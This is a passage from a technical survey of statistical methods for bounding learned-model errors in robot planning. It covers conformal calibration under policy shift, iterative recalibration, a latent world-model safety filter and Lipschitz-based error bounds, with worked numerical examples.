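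Reweighting also works poorly for whole runs. The ratio for a run is the product of the ratios for its actions, so a few runs get nearly all the weight. For example, if each of 100 commands is only 5% more likely under the new policy, the whole run is 131 times as likely.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues avoid extreme ratios by letting the new policy choose an action at most β times as often as a policy already known to be safe. The system enforces this cap by rejecting some of the new policy's proposals. If the safe policy breaks a constraint in 1% of decisions, a cap of 3 limits the new policy to 3% on the same mix of situations. The method uses data from the safe policy to find a cap that fits the user's risk limit. It requires exact action probabilities and an environment that does not change, and its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

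### Limiting the effect of one update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume a limit on how strongly the margin can affect the errors. If the margin changes by one unit, the largest error in a run from any given starting point may change by at most κ units. The engineers run the robot with the current margin r_old and compute the threshold q from the largest error in each run. The next margin r must then satisfy

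r ≥ q + κ·|r − r_old|

The second term allows for the change in errors that the new margin itself will cause. If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

- r = (q − κ·r_old)/(1 − κ) if q is at least r_old
- r = (q + κ·r_old)/(1 + κ) if q is below r_old

With a current margin of 4 cm, a new threshold of 5 cm and κ = 0.3, the next margin is 5.4 cm. If the new threshold were 3 cm, the next margin would be 3.2 cm. The calibration-conditional guarantee then holds for the next policy before the robot has used it.

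A valid κ is hard to find. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive one from limits on how fast the system, the model and the controller respond to changes, but this κ grows exponentially with the length of the run. Their proof that the margins converge also requires κ to be below 1/3.

They tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles. In the model, the robot moves exactly as commanded, but near obstacles its true motion turned away from the command by 10 to 32 degrees. They ran 20 rounds, each with 200 calibration runs and 500 evaluation runs, and set κ to 0.3. The target was 95% confidence that the error would stay within the margin throughout at least 90% of runs.

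A margin calibrated once, before the first update, achieved this in only 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating in every round without an allowance for the next change raised the figure to 87.2%, and the full method reached 99.8%. The formula uses Hoeffding's inequality and sets the threshold at the 198th smallest of 200 residuals, which would cover 98.5% of runs on average if the policy stayed the same. The shift therefore lowered coverage by about 11 percentage points when the margin made no allowance for it. The exact binomial rule would have allowed the 188th residual, so the full method's margin was probably larger than necessary.

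All three methods kept every run safe. One likely reason is that the barrier condition allows for an error pointing straight at an obstacle, and turning the velocity rarely produces such an error. The maze test therefore shows that the error guarantee can fail when the policy changes, but not that the better guarantee prevented any collisions. In a second test, on an inverted pendulum, a single calibration was enough.

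### Thresholds by region

A change of policy does less harm to the bound if the threshold already varies with the input. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) divides the inputs into regions and calibrates a separate threshold for each. If the new policy visits a difficult region more often, that region's threshold still applies.

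The policy can also shift the inputs within a region. Wang and colleagues assume that the error distributions at two inputs in the same region differ in total variation by at most a constant L_R times the distance between the inputs. In a region of diameter Δ, the error distribution therefore shifts by at most δ = L_R·Δ, and they apply the total-variation correction for a shift of that size. With δ = 2%, a 5% target again requires a rate of 3%.

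A marginal guarantee requires at least 33 residuals per region. A grid with ten divisions for each of six input variables has a million regions, so it would need at least 33 million examples. The smoothness assumption also excludes errors that are an exact function of the input. If the error is always 3.0 cm at one input and always 3.1 cm at its neighbour, the total variation distance between the two error distributions is 1, however close the inputs are. The assumption is more plausible for pedestrians, whose reactions vary. Wang and colleagues report success rates above 99.5% in simulated driving among several pedestrians. Their guarantee applies to each time step separately, not to a whole run.

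### Collecting new runs until the margin settles

The most direct remedy is to run the robot with the new margin, calibrate again, and repeat until the margin stops changing. If a 4 cm margin leads to a threshold of 5 cm, and each further centimetre of margin raises the next threshold by half a centimetre, the next margins are 5, 5.5 and 5.75 cm, and they approach 6 cm. If each centimetre raised the next threshold by 1.2 cm instead, the margins would be 5, 6.2 and 7.6 cm and would keep growing.

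Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, prove convergence under a condition of this kind. The margin affects the runs, which affect the next margin, and the combined factor must be below 1. Binny and Dixit also smooth the updates by mixing each new threshold with the previous margin.

The procedure was tested on simulated vehicles that react to each other. Each vehicle predicted where the others would go and kept a margin around the predictions, calibrated on the largest error in each run with a target of 10%. The single calibration used 1,000 runs, and the repeated version used four rounds of 250 runs each. The table gives the results for three vehicles.

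| Method | Runs with a collision | Predictions with an error above the margin | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Four rounds | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Four rounds, predictor retrained each time | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The 10% target applied to runs, but the table counts individual predictions. The share of runs with at least one error above the margin was probably higher, so four rounds without retraining missed the target. Binny and Dixit also found that this version's margins started to change again after four rounds.

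In a test with two vehicles, only one of which used a margin, the single calibration made the margin too large. Only 0.3% of predictions had an error above it, against a target of 15%, and the vehicle using it sometimes got stuck. A shift caused by the policy can therefore make the old threshold too high as well as too low.

The engineers can get a valid claim without convergence if they fix the planner and its margin at any point, make fresh runs, and count how many contain an error above the margin. If 3 of 200 runs do, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability that a run contains such an error is 3.8% at 95% confidence. This limit includes the effects of the changed route and the planner's selection, and it needs no assumption about how the policy affects the errors. But the robot has to make those 200 runs without a guarantee, and any later change to the planner requires new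 ones.

### A safety filter for a world model

The safety filter that Cao and Bansal published in September 2026 adjusts its margin during the run. Distances between the world model's vectors, or latent states, have no direct physical meaning, so the filter can't measure its margin from an obstacle in centimetres. Instead, it uses a learned safety value V(z), the lowest safety score the system will reach from latent state z if it acts as safely as possible. A negative value means failure is unavoidable.

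For each proposed action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the filter searches for the lowest V within a radius of that prediction. If the lowest V is too low, a separate safety policy takes over. After each step, an encoder infers the actual latent state from the camera image. The error is the distance between this state and the prediction. Adaptive conformal inference uses these errors to set the next radius, up to a fixed cap.

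Cao and Bansal train V on runs simulated by the world model, so the model's errors can carry over into V. V is also computed as if the best available action were taken at every step. A single escape route that exists only in the model can therefore make a dangerous state look safe, which is another case of planning favoring actions because of errors in the model.

In the slippery-region test, a simulated car had to avoid obstacles. In the slippery region, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, and none of the world model's 1,500 training runs included that region. Three earlier filters let the car collide. One of them relied on disagreement among several networks, but the networks all made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement stayed below the alarm level until the collision. The latent prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the region. The new filter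 widened its radius and steered the car away in time. These results come from individual runs, without collision rates.

The second test used a simulated Franka arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. Cao and Bansal then changed the model's time step or delayed its camera images. The new filter had the highest success rate in these tests, but the filter based on disagreement had fewer failures because it often stopped the arm altogether.

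Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each of three conditions, they replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings and let each filter intervene, for a total of 480 runs. When the tomato was jerked out of the pan, the new filter and the one based on disagreement prevented many failures, and the other two prevented few. When the camera images were ten steps old, the new filter rescued twice as many runs as the best earlier filter. These rates are rough because each condition had only 20 failed recordings.

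The theorem limits how often the latent error exceeds the radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of such steps in a run of T steps is at most

α + α_traj + ( max{α, 1 − α} + λ ) / (Tλ)

The adaptive method's target is α and its step size is λ. The cap is set so that, with probability 1 − α_cal, at most a share α_traj of a run's errors exceed it. On the real arm, α was 0.2, λ was 0.05, and α_cal and α_traj were both 0.25. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 56% of steps. The tighter one-sided limit for adaptive conformal inference would lower that 56% to 48%.

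Even a much lower figure would not guarantee safety, because the steps with excessive errors could be the ones just before a collision. If the true latent state lies within the radius, V may still be wrong there, or the safety policy may fail. The measured error may also be too small, because the encoder uses the prediction as one of its inputs. Cao and Bansal state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee, and that the filter's interventions can violate the exchangeability assumption if the calibration runs contain no recoveries. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the filter than the theorem is.

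### Error bounds from Lipschitz constants

A bound that holds at every state and action in a region avoids both the circularity and the selection problem, because it stays valid whichever action the planner picks there. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* computes such a bound as

ε = L·b + e

where e is the largest error on the training points, b is the greatest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training point, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the error. In a one-dimensional example, L = 0.19, b = 0.36 and e = 0.12 give an error bound of 0.19. The planner has to keep the predicted state at least ε inside the region's boundary, so that the system never leaves the area where the bound holds.

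The bound is probabilistic only because L is estimated. The method repeatedly measures the steepest change in error among random pairs of points and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. It then uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the limit of that distribution. The full method needs three such constants, so at 95% confidence for each, the paper's formula gives about 86% overall. This figure is exact only as the number of pairs approaches infinity, whereas the binomial rule is valid for any number of runs.

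The method also assumes that the same state and action always lead to the same outcome. If outcomes are random, two measurements at the same input can differ, which makes the slope infinite. To keep the robot close to its plan, the method needs at least as many controls as state variables. A robot with two driven wheels has only two controls for three state variables, two for position and one for heading.

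The edge of a puddle would also be a problem for the delivery robot. If the prediction error rises by 4 cm between two positions 1 mm apart, L is at least 40. With training points up to 5 cm away, the bound would be more than 2 m. If none of the sampled pairs crossed that edge, the estimate of L would be much too low, and the planner would rely on a bound that fails at the puddle.
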